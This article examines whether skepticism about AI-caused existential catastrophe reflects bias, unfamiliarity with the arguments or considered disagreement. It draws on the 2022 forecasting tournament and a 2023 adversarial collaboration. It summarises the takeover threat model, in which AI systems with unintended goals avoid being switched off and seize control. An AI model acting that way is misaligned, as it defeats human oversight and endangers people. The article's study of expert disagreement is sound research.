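# Empirical tests of whether AI catastrophe skepticism reflects bias or unfamiliarity

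## The charge against skeptics and how it could be tested

An existential catastrophe is the extinction of humanity or a collapse from which civilization never recovers. Some AI researchers think advanced AI is likely to cause one, while others think the chance is close to nil. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) cites probability estimates ranging from 99%, by Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, to effectively zero, by Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern neural networks.

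One popular explanation for such a wide gap is that people at the low end haven't read the arguments or have reasons for not wanting them to be true. Researchers can test this without waiting to see how AI turns out, because it is a claim about people rather than AI.

### Why some people expect catastrophe, and what skeptics deny

The case for expecting catastrophe has only a few steps. The version below draws on *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, a 2024 essay by Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited researchers in the field, and on AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, which states the case before criticizing it.

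1. Companies are trying to build AI that matches human experts at nearly every cognitive task, and after that AI that surpasses them.
2. Some of these systems will pursue goals, as some AI systems already do.
3. Nobody has a reliable way of giving an AI the goals its makers intend. Engineers design how a system learns, and what it learns is complicated and hard to inspect.
4. Very different goals give a system the same reasons to avoid being switched off and to gain control over its surroundings. The field's name for this is instrumental convergence.
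5. Systems with the wrong goals, and with more ability than the people trying to stop them, could take control of the future.

Skeptics are people who give this outcome a low probability, and the concerned are people who give it a high one. Skeptics doubt different steps in the argument. Some think human-level AI is impossible or centuries away. LeCun has argued that the drive to control resources and influence others comes from evolution, and that nobody has a reason to build it into a machine. Others expect that people could turn a misbehaving system off. Michael Shermer, who founded the Skeptics Society, objects that the catastrophe depends on a long chain of steps, and that a failure at any one of them would prevent it. Someone who gives each of the five steps an independent 50% chance ends up at about 3%. Yampolskiy (2021), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, answers that there are many routes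 to dangerous AI, including somebody building it on purpose, so an objection to one route doesn't rule out the others.

*Examining popular arguments against AI existential risk* reports that Timnit Gebru, Melanie Mitchell and Nick Clegg argue, among other things, that discussion of existential risk distracts from more pressing problems. A person could hold that view about priorities and still put the chance of catastrophe at 10%, so it would be a mistake to count every critic of that discussion as a skeptic about the risk.

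### The charge as its makers put it

Yampolskiy's paper collects dozens of objections to worrying about AI, replies briefly to most of them, and suggests why people hold them. According to the paper, some skeptics are outsiders with no training in the subject. Others are AI researchers whose expertise lies elsewhere, and Yampolskiy compares them to a cement expert with opinions about where to put the emergency exits. Some are skeptics by profession, and some have met only weak versions of the arguments. He writes that many commentators seem to be "completely unaware of literature on AI Risk".

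The rest of Yampolskiy's account concerns motive. He argues that people whose careers, funding and stock options depend on building AI will find it hard to accept that AI may be unsafe, and compares them to the tobacco and oil industries. He adds optimism bias, the tendency to think that bad outcomes will happen to somebody else, and confirmation bias, the tendency to read new information as support for what one already thinks. He also quotes the risk researcher Seth Baum's suggestion that machines able to outperform people threaten human self-worth, and that some people may therefore reject the prospect of such machines even if it is real.

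The unfamiliarity diagnosis is that skeptics doubt AI catastrophe because they do not know or understand the arguments for it. The bias diagnosis is that they know the arguments but do not judge them on their merits. The bias usually proposed is motivated reasoning, which means judging evidence to favor the conclusion one wants. Both diagnoses can be true of a group, but they compete as explanations of any one skeptic, because the more that person knows about the arguments, the less ignorance can explain their doubt.

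Yampolskiy calls skeptics very smart and ethical people, admits that as a safety researcher he would benefit if his field flourished, and suggests giving disputed claims to juries of scientists from other disciplines. His definition of AI risk denial is harder to defend. It includes "unwarranted doubt that contradicts the scientific consensus", but the two sides disagree about whether the doubt is warranted. The consensus is also mostly among people who work on AI safety, since he concedes in the same paper that the majority of mainstream AI researchers have been skeptical. For future systems, he thinks "skepticism" is a fairer word than "denial" because the evidence is weaker.

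In a later and longer survey, *AI Risk Skepticism*, Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023) classify doubts about AI risk "by the type of mistaken thinking involved", which leaves no category for doubts that are correct. They set out to "implicitly reveal the motivations of these critics", but say some pages later that they cannot in good faith comment on whether any skeptic has a hidden agenda. They suggest that readers put the question to both sides.

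Milder versions of the charge are more common now. Bengio says that many of the "no worry" arguments he has heard are intuitions, held by people who feel certain but offer no convincing chain of reasoning. Field writes that skepticism "may stem more from unfamiliarity" with the safety literature than from disagreement with its premises. Mounk, in *The Peculiar Persistence of the AI Denialists*, applies the language of denial to journalists who dismiss AI as incompetent. That is different from doubting that AI will cause a catastrophe, since many people who are impressed by AI don't expect it to kill everyone.

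People who worry about AI are accused of bias too. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which maps arguments made in debates about AI risk, records six speakers who attribute complacency to motivated thinking, self-censorship or denial, two who attribute fear of AI to fiction and culture, and one who attributes it to men's anxiety about their status. In 2017 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned about advanced AI, answered this kind of charge by arguing that once you have heard someone's reasons, whether they look like a crank should count for much less. That is a good answer, and it also applies to skeptics who have given reasons.

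### Debunking arguments and higher-order evidence

Philosophers call this kind of attack a debunking argument, meaning an argument that a belief deserves less trust because of what caused it, whether or not the belief is true. Ballantyne (2015), in *Debunking Biased Thinkers (Including Ourselves)*, discusses an example from the philosopher David Christensen. You are at a high-school music contest, and you are quite sure Kirsten played much better than Aksel. The man in the next seat says the opposite, and you then learn that he is Aksel's father.

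You will probably now give his opinion less weight, and you'd be right to, even though you have learned nothing new about the music. You have learned something about how far to trust his judgment of it. This is higher-order evidence, which is evidence about how reliable your own or someone else's judgment is, rather than about the question itself. Bias and fatigue are ordinary sources of it, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Evidence*. If you are Kirsten's aunt, for example, you have reason to give your own opinion of the music less weight.

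Aksel may still have played better. Debunking arguments cannot show by themselves that a belief is false, as Korman (2019), in *Debunking arguments*, points out. What they can do is take away a reason for holding it. *Instrumentalism and Higher Order Defeat* works through the numbers for an instrument that answers a yes-or-no question. Suppose you begin with probability *p* that the answer is yes, and the instrument is right with probability *r* whichever answer is true. If it reads "yes", your new probability should be

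*pr* / (*pr* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *r*)).

An instrument no more reliable than a coin flip has *r* = 0.5, and the expression reduces to *p*. Whether you started at 80% or 40%, you stay there. So even completely debunking a skeptic would only return you to the probability you held before the skeptic spoke, and would not be a reason to expect catastrophe.

The father is an easy case because you already know that fathers tend to favor their children. Ballantyne then supposes that this father judges music contests for a living and has special training in avoiding bias. Now the family tie alone can't tell you how much to trust his opinion. Ballantyne also warns against concluding that an opponent must be biased because you are right and he is neither stupid nor uninformed, since anyone could use that reasoning to dismiss anyone who disagrees with them.

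### Three claims that people run together

Yampolskiy's paper contains three claims, and they need different evidence:

- **Many skeptics have not met the arguments.** This is the complaint about commentators who don't know the literature.
- **Skeptics who study the arguments stop being skeptics.** In Yampolskiy's view, "a sharp mind" that reads the best work on the subject will find it hard to go on doubting that the work has scientific merit.
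- **Skeptics' opinions therefore deserve little weight.** For public intellectuals without formal training in the area, Yampolskiy says this lack "should significantly discount importance of opinion". He adds that nobody can contribute meaningfully without knowing what the discussion is about.

The claims at the top of this list don't imply the ones at the bottom, as a hypothetical case shows. Suppose eighty out of a hundred skeptics have never read a case for AI catastrophe. Those eighty are given the best books and papers, plenty of time, and someone to answer their questions. Afterward, seventy-five of them can state the argument in a form its defenders accept, but still put the chance of catastrophe below 1%. Most of the skeptics were unfamiliar with the arguments, as charged, but learning them did not end the doubt.

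In hindsight, discarding the opinions of the eighty also looks wrong. Studying the literature hardly changed those opinions, so they didn't depend on ignorance of it. They may have been based on experience of how AI systems behave, or on how earlier predictions of technological disaster turned out. A physicist can reasonably doubt a perpetual-motion machine without reading the blueprints. Nothing anyone knows about the future of AI is as certain as the laws of thermodynamics, and a skeptic's general grounds may be poor, but showing that they are poor requires addressing the grounds themselves, and pointing out what the skeptic hasn't read is not enough.

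If the reading alarmed all eighty, that would not settle everything either, because some bad arguments are persuasive too.

### What each diagnosis predicts

A third explanation gets less attention than bias or unfamiliarity. It is considered disagreement, in which skeptics understand the arguments and reasonably find them weak. The three explanations imply different answers about what skeptics know, how they respond when they encounter the arguments, and what they do when the world changes. Researchers have since studied parts of all three questions.

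| | Unfamiliarity | Bias | Considered disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Knowledge of the arguments** | Skeptics know less than the concerned and misstate the case | Skeptics may know the case well | Skeptics can state the case accurately and say which step they reject |
| **Response to exposure** | Concern rises, most of all among those who knew least | Little change; skeptics judge unwelcome arguments more harshly than welcome ones of the same quality | Little change, unless the material contains something new to them |
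| **Response to new events** | Skeptics miss what an event implies, and update once somebody explains it | Skeptics explain unwelcome events away, or revise what would have counted | Skeptics update about as much as they said beforehand that they would |

Each test in the table has a weakness. If skeptics turn out to know less about the arguments, that fits the unfamiliarity diagnosis, but their doubt could also have come first, since people who find an argument weak on first hearing may not read further. Exposing people to the arguments and measuring whether their views change avoids this problem, provided the material is good enough, because skeptics may be unmoved by a thin summary simply because it is thin.

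Events are hard to use as a test of bias because they bear on some objections and not others. Rapid progress in AI should trouble a skeptic who thought human-level systems were centuries away. A skeptic who expected the progress, but also expected people to keep control of the results, has much less reason to reconsider, so holding to the same view is no sign of bias.

The bias diagnosis also predicts that if money and career interests drive skepticism, it should be most common among people whose income and careers are most at stake. The same test applies to safety researchers, whose jobs depend on other people taking the danger seriously. Every cell of the table has a counterpart for people concerned about catastrophe, who may be unfamiliar with the best objections, attached to their conclusion, or simply persuaded.

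### How much a result should count

Almost any result will fit more than one of these explanations to some degree, so what matters is how much better it fits one than another. The likelihood ratio measures this by dividing the probability of the result if one hypothesis is true by its probability if the rival hypothesis is true.

Suppose you think unfamiliarity and considered disagreement are equally likely to explain a group's skepticism, so your odds are 1 to 1. An experiment then finds that the skeptics became more concerned after reading the arguments. If that result had a 60% chance under unfamiliarity and a 30% chance under considered disagreement, the likelihood ratio is 2, and your odds for unfamiliarity rise to 2 to 1, a probability of two-thirds. Someone who started with odds of 1 to 9 for unfamiliarity would move to 2 to 9, or about 18%. They could accept the experiment completely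 and still think unfamiliarity is probably not the explanation.

Finding no rise in concern would also have been evidence. On the same numbers, that result had a 40% chance if the skepticism came from unfamiliarity and a 70% chance if it came from considered disagreement. It would have moved the odds of unfamiliarity from even to 4 to 7, a probability of about 36%.

Asking skeptics to read the arguments is a poor test for bias, because a biased skeptic and one who understands the arguments but finds them weak are both likely to keep their views. If the chance of no change is 70% in either case, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the result doesn't change the odds that the skeptic is biased. Ten more experiments with the same probabilities wouldn't change them either. A useful test needs an outcome that is more likely under one explanation than the other. For example, skeptics could name in advance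 the events that would raise their risk estimates, and researchers could check whether they raise them when those events happen.

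## The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute paid specialists and skilled generalist forecasters to debate the chances of human extinction. The generalists were far more skeptical of the danger from AI than the specialists. If this was because they didn't know the arguments, months of discussion with people who did should have made them more worried, but they finished slightly less worried than they started. Participants and commentators have since disagreed about whether the discussion was good enough to count as a test.

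### Who took part and how the organizers paid them

The tournament had 169 participants, of whom 89 were superforecasters and 80 were experts. Some accounts reverse these figures, but McCluskey (2023), in *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, reports that 88 superforecasters answered the question about extinction from AI, so there must have been more than 80 of them.

Superforecasters are people who did unusually well in psychologist Philip Tetlock's research at predicting things like foreign elections and the price of gold a year or two ahead. The experts had published or worked on AI, nuclear war, biological threats or existential risk in general, but were not a random sample of their fields. Readers commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* quote its figures that about 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup,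 compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Worry about AI is common in the effective altruism movement.

Ezra Karger, an economist who helped run the tournament, calls the experts a convenience sample in Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. He thinks selection could have biased the results in either direction. The most worried experts may have been too busy to spend months on forecasts, while three superforecasters told him they wouldn't join because they thought the experts were wrong.

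Participants first made forecasts alone. They then revised them in teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. Next, the organizers merged the teams so that superforecasters and experts had to engage with each other. Finally, each team read other teams' forecasts. Everyone answered the questions about existential risk and a random selection of 45 shorter-run questions, and explained their answers in writing. Karger puts the total at more than five million words.

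It is difficult to pay people for accurate forecasts about extinction because, as Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) had noted in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, forecasters learn too slowly whether they were right. The organizers set money aside to reward accurate short-run forecasts in 2024 and 2030. For later dates, participants gave their own forecasts without pay, then predicted what the superforecasters and the experts would say. They were rewarded for getting close, a method called reciprocal scoring. Karger and his colleagues had tried it on short-run questions with 1,500 members of the public. People paid to predict superforecasters' answers did about as well as people paid for accuracy, and both groups did better than people paid for neither. Nobody knows whether this result holds for questions about 2100.

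Teammates also voted on who had written the most useful comments and explanations, and the winners received cash prizes for persuasion.

### What they predicted

A catastrophe, for the tournament's purposes, was the death of at least 10% of the world's people within five years. Extinction included any fall in the population to below 5,000. These are the median forecasts for 2100, with each risk judged by the experts on that risk:

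| Event by 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 12% | 2.13% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% |
| Extinction caused by nuclear war | 0.5% | 0.07% |
| Extinction from non-human causes, such as asteroids | 0.004% | About the same |
| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |

Both groups estimated the risk from asteroids using a long record of past impacts, and they got the same answer. This agreement rules out the idea that the experts were more pessimistic about everything.

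The superforecasters also expected AI to keep advancing, but more slowly than the experts did. They thought an advanced AI system, which the organizers defined by a long list of capabilities, would arrive by 2060, while the experts said 2046. They expected AI to have written three *New York Times* bestsellers by 2050, compared with 2038 for the experts. The groups disagreed much more about the effects of these advances. AI experts saw a 25% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in at least one year before 2100, while superforecasters put the chance at 2% to 3%. According to Karger, the less worried participants were also more confident that people would solve alignment (getting AI systems to act on human values) and decline to use systems that looked dangerous.

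Some of the doubt was specific to extinction. Several teams wrote that killing all but 5,000 people would be extremely hard, given how many live in deserts, on small islands or in tribes with no outside contact. Someone who believes that could still expect AI to take permanent control of the world. That would be an existential catastrophe by the usual definition, but the organizers didn't ask about it. The difficulty of killing the last survivors also can't explain why the superforecasters gave a much lower probability than the experts did to a catastrophe that kills one person in ten.

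People who gave high estimates of AI risk also tended to give high estimates for nuclear war and biological threats. This is evidence against the simplest unfamiliarity explanation, because if superforecasters doubted AI risk only because they hadn't read about AI, that wouldn't explain why they doubted the other risks too. The correlation could reflect people's general view of how fragile the world is, which might be a considered judgment or just temperament. Karger says he can't tell which.

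### How little either side moved

In the first round, when participants forecast privately, the AI experts' median probability of extinction from AI was 6% and the superforecasters' was 0.5%. By the end, the medians were 3% and 0.38%. The gap shrank from 5.5 percentage points to about 2.6, but the experts' median was still about eight times the superforecasters', down from twelve times.

The limited convergence came from the experts moving toward the superforecasters. The superforecasters moved away from the experts, and McCluskey found that they also became more skeptical about AI risk generally. Karger puts little weight on the change because the usual significance test assumes that the forecasts were independent, which they weren't, and because other things were happening in the world at the same time.

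Dropout also complicates the comparison, because 51% of the experts dropped out but only 19% of the superforecasters did. If the more worried experts left, the experts' median would have fallen without anybody changing their mind. Karger considers this a serious problem for measuring changes of view, though his impression is that the people who left wouldn't have changed their views much anyway. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that few minds changed even among the most active participants.

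Taken at face value, this counts against the unfamiliarity diagnosis. On the invented numbers from the previous section, it would lower the probability of unfamiliarity from 50% to about 36%. But those numbers assume that the skeptics really encountered the arguments. If the discussion was so poor that unfamiliar skeptics would have kept their views 65% of the time, instead of 40%, the probability would fall only to 48%, and the four-month tournament would provide almost no evidence about the diagnosis.

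### Whether the discussion was good enough

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, thought the tournament probably gave participants too little time to take in the case for AI extinction. In the essay behind the Astral Codex Ten Podcast's *The Extinction Tournament* (2023), he argued that many of them, perhaps including some of the AI experts, had not met the case before, and that even a smart person would need more than a couple of months of discussion shared with a dozen other subjects. One of his readers replied that the case isn't quantum physics and that anyone can follow it. Both could be right, because the outline takes a few minutes to learn, but judging whether machine learning is heading toward systems that could cause extinction takes much longer.

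Peter McCluskey took part in the tournament as a superforecaster. He was more worried about AI than most of the other superforecasters and believed he knew as much about AI risk as any expert he met. He noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning. The organizers had spread the discussion over 59 questions, and he thought it stopped being productive after a couple of weeks, although the persuasion stages lasted nearly three months. Many superforecasters suspected that recent progress in AI was more of the hype that had disappointed people before, and he couldn't get them to look closely enough to see why he disagreed.

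McCluskey's main success was with someone who believed nobody knew how an AI could understand cause and effect. He pointed this person to the work of Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who developed a mathematics of causation, and the person came to think the problem might be solvable. An expert who commented on McCluskey's account also remembered persuading quite a few people to raise their estimates by mentioning considerations they had missed and clearing up misreadings of the questions. The unfamiliarity diagnosis predicts such changes of mind, but there were too few to raise the superforecasters' median.

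Other participants, including Damien Laird, described discussion fading on their teams. One commenter on the institute's announcement spent about 90 minutes on a single early forecast, but often waited more than a week for feedback and had forgotten the details by the time it came. The same person never got to know their teammates, a dozen mostly anonymous usernames. Another commenter had never had a conversation in a comment thread that changed both people's minds, and had wanted to set up calls instead.

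Both sides complained that the other was ignorant. A participant who responded to Alexander's essay agreed with McCluskey that the discussion was shallow, but said that the concerned participants were the ones who mostly had a surface-level understanding of machine learning and hadn't dealt with the serious technical criticism of their position. If both were right, the tournament is weak evidence of what informed people would conclude, and it gives no reason to attribute only the skeptics' views to unfamiliarity.

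Karger, who read the exchanges as they happened, found some excellent and others like "two 10-year-olds arguing about something they didn't really understand". Often an expert would cite the estimate in a book by the philosopher Toby Ord, a superforecaster would ask why anyone should trust one philosopher's opinion, and the discussion would stall. Karger replies to critics that any study can be faulted for too little engagement, and that this one got more from experts and superforecasters than earlier studies of the subject had. His reply is fair and gives critics a reason to say in advance how much discussion would satisfy them, but it doesn't show that these discussions were deep. The Forecasting Research Institute later brought 22 people together to debate only AI, partly to address the objection.

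### Were the most worried participants biased?

In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, the version of the study in the *International Journal of Forecasting*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) propose a psychological explanation for the persistent disagreement. Their evidence for it concerns the people most worried about AI. They think the lack of movement would be puzzling if participants were methodically revising their probabilities as they weighed the evidence. It is less puzzling if participants were looking for evidence that confirmed what they already thought, and did so more freely when events were less likely to embarrass them. For example, someone who badly predicts next year's gold price will find out within a year, but participants are unlikely to hear much about a bad forecast for 2100.

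Two findings fit this explanation. Strong proponents of AI risk made particularly extreme forecasts over the long range but not the short range, and they overestimated other people's long-range forecasts of AI risk.

Under reciprocal scoring, participants also predicted other people's forecasts. These predictions are valuable because researchers can check them immediately, unlike most of a long-range forecast. Suppose a participant puts the chance of extinction from AI at 20% and predicts that the superforecasters' median will be 5%. The median was 0.38%, so the prediction is about thirteen times too high. The institute also found that the participants who best predicted others' answers gave lower estimates of risk from every source.

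The tournament's most direct evidence of bias is about the concerned side, whereas the usual charge is that the skeptics are biased. It is unclear how much this evidence proves.

The contrast between long-range and short-range forecasts is weak evidence, because someone who had weighed everything impeccably could show it too. People who worry about AI usually argue that it will become dangerous once it is much more capable than it was in 2022, so they should give a low probability of catastrophe for the next few years and a high one for the end of the century. Karger makes a related point in the interview, that an exponential curve is hard to tell from a flat line near its beginning. People can therefore agree about 2024 even if they disagree completely about 2100. Events did not settle who had the better judgment either, since the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get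 right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* found no correlation between short-run accuracy and beliefs about existential risk.

The overestimates are harder to explain away, because concern about AI doesn't require anyone to be wrong about what superforecasters think. Still, most people use their own opinion as a rough guide to other people's, which is sensible when the other answers are hidden. Suppose everyone guesses a number halfway between their own forecast and the true median of 0.38%. Someone at 30% will guess about 15% and be wrong by about 15 points, while someone at 0.01% will guess about 0.2% and be wrong by less than a fifth of a point. Only the worried person will look badly out of touch, even though both gave equal weight to their own opinions.

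Measuring errors as ratios makes the comparison fairer. If both people instead guess halfway on a logarithmic scale, the worried one is too high by a factor of nine and the skeptic too low by a factor of six. A good test for one-sided bias would check whether the firmest skeptics underestimated other people's forecasts by similar factors, and whether the strong proponents misjudged opinion on subjects they cared less about, such as asteroids.

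Knowing one another may also have played a part. The superforecasters were better than the experts at predicting other participants' forecasts, but only because they were better at predicting those of fellow superforecasters, a small community whose members have spent years comparing forecasts. The two groups were about equally good at predicting the experts' forecasts.

The standoff doesn't require bias. Suppose an expert at 3% and a superforecaster at 0.38% hear a new argument and agree that it is twice as likely to come up in a world where AI causes extinction as in one where it doesn't. By Bayes' rule, the expert should move to 5.8% and the superforecaster to 0.76%. Both have updated correctly, but they are now further apart in percentage points. This can't explain why they learned so little from each other's *opinions*. Forecasters who think someone is informed and careful should usually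 move some way toward that person's view, because the disagreement is evidence that they may have made a mistake. People on both sides mostly didn't, so either they had a low opinion of each other's judgment or they gave it less weight than it deserved.

The finding is decent evidence that the most worried participants didn't realize how unusual their view was. It is much weaker evidence that they formed that view by looking only for confirmation. The same lack of feedback about 2100 could also have let a careless skeptic's mistakes go uncorrected.

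### The same people, at 2% and at one in 30 million

The organizers also surveyed several hundred members of the public recruited online. When asked for percentages in the ordinary way, respondents gave a median of 2% for extinction from AI by 2100 and 5% for extinction from any cause, which put them between the superforecasters and the experts on AI.

The researchers then asked the same respondents again, this time for odds in the form "one in X", and gave them eight or ten examples of events with known probabilities, some of them very rare. One example was the chance of dying from a lightning strike, which is about one in 300,000. The median estimate for extinction from AI fell by a factor of 600,000, to one in 30 million, and the median for extinction from any cause was now one in 15 million.

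The lower numbers don't necessarily show what people really believe. When Karger and his colleagues removed the rarest examples from the list, several people chose the lowest number that remained. They may have meant "as unlikely as anything on your list". The original format could push answers too high, because someone who thinks in whole percentages has no option between zero and 1%. The change to odds and the addition of examples also happened together, so it isn't clear how much each contributed.

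An employee of the institute, commenting on its announcement, expected a smaller effect among the tournament's participants, because most of the experts had settled views and superforecasters are used to handling probabilities. That is plausible, but as of September 2024 nobody had tested this on the participants. A reader pointed out that an effect a thousand times smaller than the public's would still be large. It would be a factor of 600, compared with a factor of eight between the AI experts and the superforecasters.

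Small probabilities are hard to interpret in studies of skeptics. Two skeptics who answer 0.1% and 0.0001% may hold the same belief, that AI extinction is possible but not worth planning around. If a skeptic's estimate falls from 0.1% to 0.0001% during a study, it could mean that they found the arguments worse than expected, or only that they compared the risk with a familiar rare event, such as being struck by lightning. Changes between 5% and 50% are easier to interpret because people have everyday experience of events that likely, but hardly any skeptics give answers in that range.

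The words people use for their own position also don't reliably show how likely they think catastrophe is. Karger recalls an interview in which Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, was asked for the probability that AI would cause human extinction. Khan said she had to be an optimist and gave a figure of about 15%, five times the median estimate of the tournament's AI experts.

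## Whether skeptics understood the arguments in the 2023 adversarial collaboration

One complaint about the 2022 tournament was that its skeptics never properly engaged with the arguments for catastrophe. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute gave 11 skeptics a much better chance to do so. They spent eight weeks on the subject with 11 people who were concerned about the risk. By the end, the skeptics could list most of the other side's main arguments, and their median estimate of the risk had gone from 0.10% to 0.12%.

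The 2023 adversarial collaboration provides the most direct evidence on whether skeptics doubt AI catastrophe because they don't know the arguments. It counts against that explanation for the 11 skeptics who took part, but the group was small, and the researchers had chosen them for their low estimates of the risk.

### How the collaboration worked

*AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience*, by Mellers, Yuan and colleagues, describes adversarial collaboration as a way for opposing scientists to design decisive tests together. Often a neutral umpire encourages each side to describe the other's view fairly and to say in advance what evidence would change its own. The institute's participants couldn't run a decisive test, because nobody can yet check whether AI will cause a catastrophe by 2100. They had to explain each other's views and look for cruxes, mostly questions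 that would be settled by 2030.

Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues published the results in March 2024 as *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. An overlapping team has since written *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, which Tetlock's October 2025 CV lists as a 2025 paper in *Risk Analysis*.

All the skeptics had taken part in the tournament, put the chance of extinction from AI below 1%, and impressed the researchers or other participants with their reasoning. Nine were superforecasters and two were domain experts. The concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew about AI, and the institute expected them to put the chance of existential catastrophe above 10%. It started with names from the staff of Open Philanthropy, a foundation that has funded much AI safety research and also funded this project. It then searched more widely, including at research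 groups such as Rethink Priorities and Epoch. Several of the concerned participants also had strong forecasting records.

To prepare, the skeptics read *The Most Important Century*, a series of essays by Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, along with other material on AI risk that the foundation's staff recommended. Most of them also attended three one-hour sessions where they could question AI risk experts from DeepMind, the British government's research agency ARIA, and Open Philanthropy.

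Every two weeks, each participant had an hour-long video call with someone from the other side, and each had to summarize the other's views. Moderators ran about 35 of these calls. Most of the remaining discussion took place on an online forum, where moderators stepped in a few times when exchanges turned combative.

The institute paid participants by the hour, for up to ten hours a week. The median skeptic worked 80 hours and the median concerned participant worked 31. The skeptics had more to read and more sessions to attend, but they also chose to spend longer on their forecasts. Because only the skeptics received the extra teaching, the project was a better test of whether they were missing something than of whether the concerned participants were.

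### What happened to the forecasts

An existential catastrophe, in this project, meant either human extinction or an unrecoverable collapse. A collapse counted if the world's annual economic output stayed below $1 trillion, or its population below 1 million, for at least a million years. These were the forecasts that AI would cause one by 2100:

| | Median | Mean | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skeptics, at the start | 0.10% | 0.54% | 0.0000001% to 3% |
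| Skeptics, at the end | 0.12% | 0.46% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned, at the start | 25% | 28.4% | 4% to 65% |
| Concerned, at the end | 20% | 23.8% | 2.4% to 55% |

Five skeptics raised their forecasts, four lowered them, and another raised theirs only to correct a typing error. This is about what you would expect if the eight weeks had no consistent effect on their forecasts. The median rose slightly and the mean fell slightly. The lowest forecast rose from one in a billion to one in a million, but a change between numbers that small may not mean much.

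Six of the concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised them. If each of the six had been equally likely to go up or down, they would all have moved the same way only about 3% of the time. But the skeptics' arguments seem to have had little to do with it. Three of the six said they lowered their forecasts because governments and the public were starting to pay attention to the dangers of AI after the recent release of GPT-4. One of these three went from 60% to 30%, partly because a slowdown in AI research now seemed more likely.

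A fourth had learned more about how often other species went extinct after humans appeared. A fifth now expected some of the bad outcomes to be AI takeovers that didn't meet the project's definition of a catastrophe, so their forecast could fall even if they were just as worried. The sixth gave no explanation.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, commented on the Forecasting Research Institute's 2024 Effective Altruism Forum post, *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk (FRI)*. He wrote that the project's definition of existential catastrophe covered only about a quarter of the existential catastrophe he expected from AI takeover, because he would expect a typical takeover to leave a booming economy and at least some people alive. Josh Rosenberg, who led the report, replied that the project's concerned advisers had thought the definition covered enough. He added that the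 sides were still far apart on the chance of AI killing more than 60% of humanity within five years, with medians of 32% for the concerned participants and 1% for the skeptics.

That answer doesn't fully meet Greenblatt's objection, because an AI could take control of the future without killing most people.

It's also normal for people to finish an adversarial collaboration without agreeing. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* asked scholars whether theirs had changed their own or their opponents' beliefs. About 34% reported a change, 24% reported none, and about 41% said it was complicated. Those scholars usually had new experimental results to discuss, while participants in the AI project had mainly each other's reasoning. As Rosenberg and colleagues point out, a discussion doesn't supply much new evidence about what AI will do.

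### How well each side could state the other's case

At the end of the project, the researchers asked participants for the three best arguments each side had put forward. They grouped the answers into themes, then compared the arguments each side gave for its own position with those the other side attributed to it.

| Argument | Who makes it | Did the other side list it? |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction requires many things to go wrong | Skeptics | Yes |
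| Killing everyone is hard | Skeptics | Yes |
| The case for danger is mostly theory, without real-life examples | Skeptics | Yes |
| People will probably keep AI under control | Skeptics | Yes |
| There is little evidence that AI will want to harm large numbers of people | Skeptics | No |
| 2100 is too soon for AI that dangerous | Skeptics | No |
| Survival requires many things to go right | Concerned | No |
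| Past events are a poor guide to a technology this new | Concerned | Yes |
| AI is progressing very fast | Concerned | Yes |
| Instrumental convergence is likely | Concerned | Yes |
| Alignment is a hard problem | Concerned | Yes |
| Incentives will make developers careless | Concerned | Yes |

Some of the matches are close. Riley (all names are aliases assigned by the researchers), one of the concerned participants, wrote that there were strong incentives to keep developing AI whether or not anyone solved alignment. Kim, a skeptic, summarized the worry as "Even if humans could deploy AGI safely, they won't", where AGI means AI with human-level general ability. James, another skeptic, called extinction "really hard", and Zoe, who was concerned, granted that killing everyone would probably require an AI that actively wanted to.

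Blake, another skeptic, wrote from the concerned side's perspective and accused his own team of "smug dismissiveness" and of having no convincing answer to instrumental convergence. This suggests he had some idea of how the concerned side saw the skeptics.

The skeptics' list omitted one of the concerned side's six arguments, while the concerned side's list omitted two of the skeptics' six. If anything, this suggests that the concerned side was less familiar with its opponents' case than the skeptics were.

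Alex Lawsen, a participant in the project, drew attention in the forum discussion to the argument the skeptics missed, which was the first on the concerned side's list. The skeptics reach a low number by multiplying the chances of each step toward catastrophe, and this argument applies the same arithmetic to survival. Suppose survival requires three independent things to go right, such as solving alignment, getting every leading company to use the solution, and preventing anyone else from building something dangerous. If each has a 70% chance, all three happen only 34% of the time, and the risk is 66%. The answer therefore depends on whether you take safety or disaster as the outcome that needs explaining. Someone who has missed this will struggle to see how a reasonable person could put the risk at 25%.

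Still, the skeptics may have heard the argument even though they left it out. The survey asked for the *best* arguments, so a skeptic who knew this one but thought it weak had good reason to list others. Rosenberg and colleagues quote only one concerned participant, Yael, giving it in the survey. At least one skeptic, Blake, did hear it, on a call where Wesley, a concerned participant, said that there were many ways the future could go and very few of them left humans alive.

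The concerned side's omissions may partly result from how the researchers categorized the arguments. Yael included the idea that there would be no point in an AI killing everybody, which is close to the skeptics' argument about what AI will want, but the researchers categorized it under the difficulty of killing everyone.

The lists also describe groups rather than individuals, so they could include things that most members didn't know. Only two of the 11 skeptics are quoted in the survey on instrumental convergence, although it is one of the main steps in the case for catastrophe. At least one more knew about it, since Gus wrote on the forum that he had followed the arguments and distrusted them, as he distrusted most thought experiments.

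### Whether a good summary means understanding

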